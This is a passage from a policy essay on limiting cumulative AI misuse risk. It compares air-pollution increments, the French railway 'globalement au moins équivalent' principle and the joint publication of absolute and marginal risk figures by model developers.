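The United States limits some air pollution in this way. Under the Clean Air Act's Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme, the air in a clean area may get dirtier only by a set amount. The Act defines the baseline as the pollution in an area when the first applicant there seeks a permit under the programme. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review*, a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2007, describes an "increment" as the maximum increase allowed above that baseline. Suppose the baseline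 is 10 units and the increment is 4. If the first factory adds 3, the next can add only 1.

The national air-quality standard also sets an absolute limit. When EPA decided in 2005 to keep its increments for nitrogen dioxide, it explained that they protect national parks and other areas that already meet that standard. If the standard were 13 units in the example, the second factory couldn't add anything, even with one unit of the increment left. Applied to AI, this would mean limiting both the attacker's total chance of success and how much that chance has risen since 2023.

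The rules also cover changes to a state's plan for controlling pollution. According to the eCFR, the online federal code of regulations, a state that wants to allow worse air than the baseline must show that the change won't "cause or contribute to" a violation of the increment. The state could hardly defend the change by arguing that other sources would have broken the limit anyway.

Small additions are still a problem. In 2010 EPA added increments for fine particles, along with "significant impact levels" for screening out sources with very small effects. A federal appeals court threw out parts of that rule in 2013. If an AI regulator approved every release that added less than 0.5 points, without considering their combined effect, all ten models in the example would pass.

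A cumulative limit favours whoever comes first. Evans and van der Vaart call the American programme unnecessary and essentially a way to hold back development in the Sun Belt, the country's fast-growing south. Oren (2018), in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, replies that it has flaws but helps protect national parks and prevent local concentrations of pollution. In AI, the developers of today's leading models could use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for a newcomer whose model was far more useful to medicine. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by auctioning the allowance or holding some of it back.

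Reckless rivals are a greater problem in regulating AI than in regulating air pollution. A factory can't legally start up without its permit, but a foreign company can publish a model's weights without permission from an American or European regulator. If that release used up the allowance, a careful developer could not release a model that added even 0.2 points. A factory can also cut its emissions later and make room for others, whereas nobody can recall published weights. An AI regulator could make room mainly by improving society's defences or by requiring stronger safeguards on closed models.

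The limit is easier on some later models when an earlier one can substitute for them. If A is already public, B adds nothing to the attacker's chance of success, so B would pass even with the allowance used up. Accidents are more like factory smoke, where a second factory adds to the first one's, because each new group of users adds to the total harm.

The regulator would also need to keep estimating the attacker's chance of success with everything available to him. The EPA can check its air pollution models against readings from monitoring stations. No comparable measurements exist for the chance that somebody makes a pathogen, and even Hong and colleagues' large trial left a very wide range of possible effects. A limit of 2 points could rest only on rough expert estimates.

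### The railway rule: at least as safe as what exists

European railways use a comparison that depends less on a total. In France, *Décret n° 2017-440* (2017) sets safety rules for guided public transport, such as metros and trams. STRMTG, the French state body for the safety of such systems, quotes a principle called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), which is close to the GAMAB rule mentioned earlier. A new system, or a changed part of an old one, must provide overall safety at least equivalent to the existing level for passengers, staff and third parties. *Décret n° 2022-664* (2022) has a similar rule for local passenger lines, which can also be compared with lines that run comparable services. The principle now extends to automated road transport, according to STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025).

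Applied literally to AI, the principle would allow B because A is already as dangerous. But railway companies can only compare themselves with a reference system, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". An unguarded model that a rival published last month has no such record. A developer whose safeguards hold the attacker to 3% therefore couldn't cite B as a reason to allow him 5%.

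The same regulation has a partial remedy for small steps. A company that changes a railway must decide whether the change is "significant", which triggers a full risk assessment. Under one criterion, "additionality", it must also count recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant at the time. Suppose anything above 0.5 points counted as significant for AI. The first release, at 0.4, would need no full assessment, but the second would bring the total to 0.8 and trigger one. The count would then start again, so every second release would get a full assessment. This would slow the drift but not cap it, since each assessment might allow another 0.8 points.

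Developers could apply this rule themselves if an outside body approved the reference models. As under the European Code, they would need detailed information about a reference, which favours a company with a long line of its own models over a new entrant. The railway regulation also allows two alternatives to a reference system, following a recognised code of practice or estimating the risk explicitly. A new entrant in AI could estimate the risk explicitly, but at greater expense. The rule works better for railways because they have years of accident records, whereas there are hardly any records of the misuse that AI developers worry about most.

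### Publishing both figures

The least demanding option is for each developer to report absolute and marginal risk together. After B's release, A's developer would publish three numbers:

- the attacker's chance of success with A (5%);
- what A adds to search engines and textbooks (3 points);
- what A adds to the best other model he could use (0 points).

In the ten-release example, the last developer would publish 6%, 4 points and 0.4 points. A reader who saw only the 0.4 points would think that little had changed, and one who saw only the 6% couldn't tell that this developer was responsible for a small part of the increase.

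A developer can do this without a rival's permission, a regulator's approval or any agreement on how to divide the harm. A trial could supply the figures by adding a third group that uses the rival's model. That would be expensive, because a trial large enough to tell 2% from 5% would then need about 2,900 people, so most developers would have to publish estimates with wide ranges. They would also all have to assume the same kind of attacker to make their estimates comparable.

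Companies have a legal reason to avoid publishing the absolute figure. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company's liability may be greatest if it recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them to match a competitor, because it can no longer call the harm unforeseeable. A published estimate would be good evidence that the company had recognised the risk. Legislators may therefore have to require both figures. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so California could require them to include the figures there.

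Reporting by itself would not stop the attacker's chance of success from tripling, even if all ten developers published honest figures. But the rise from 2.4% to 6% would be public, and a government that wanted to set a cumulative limit could start from those figures.
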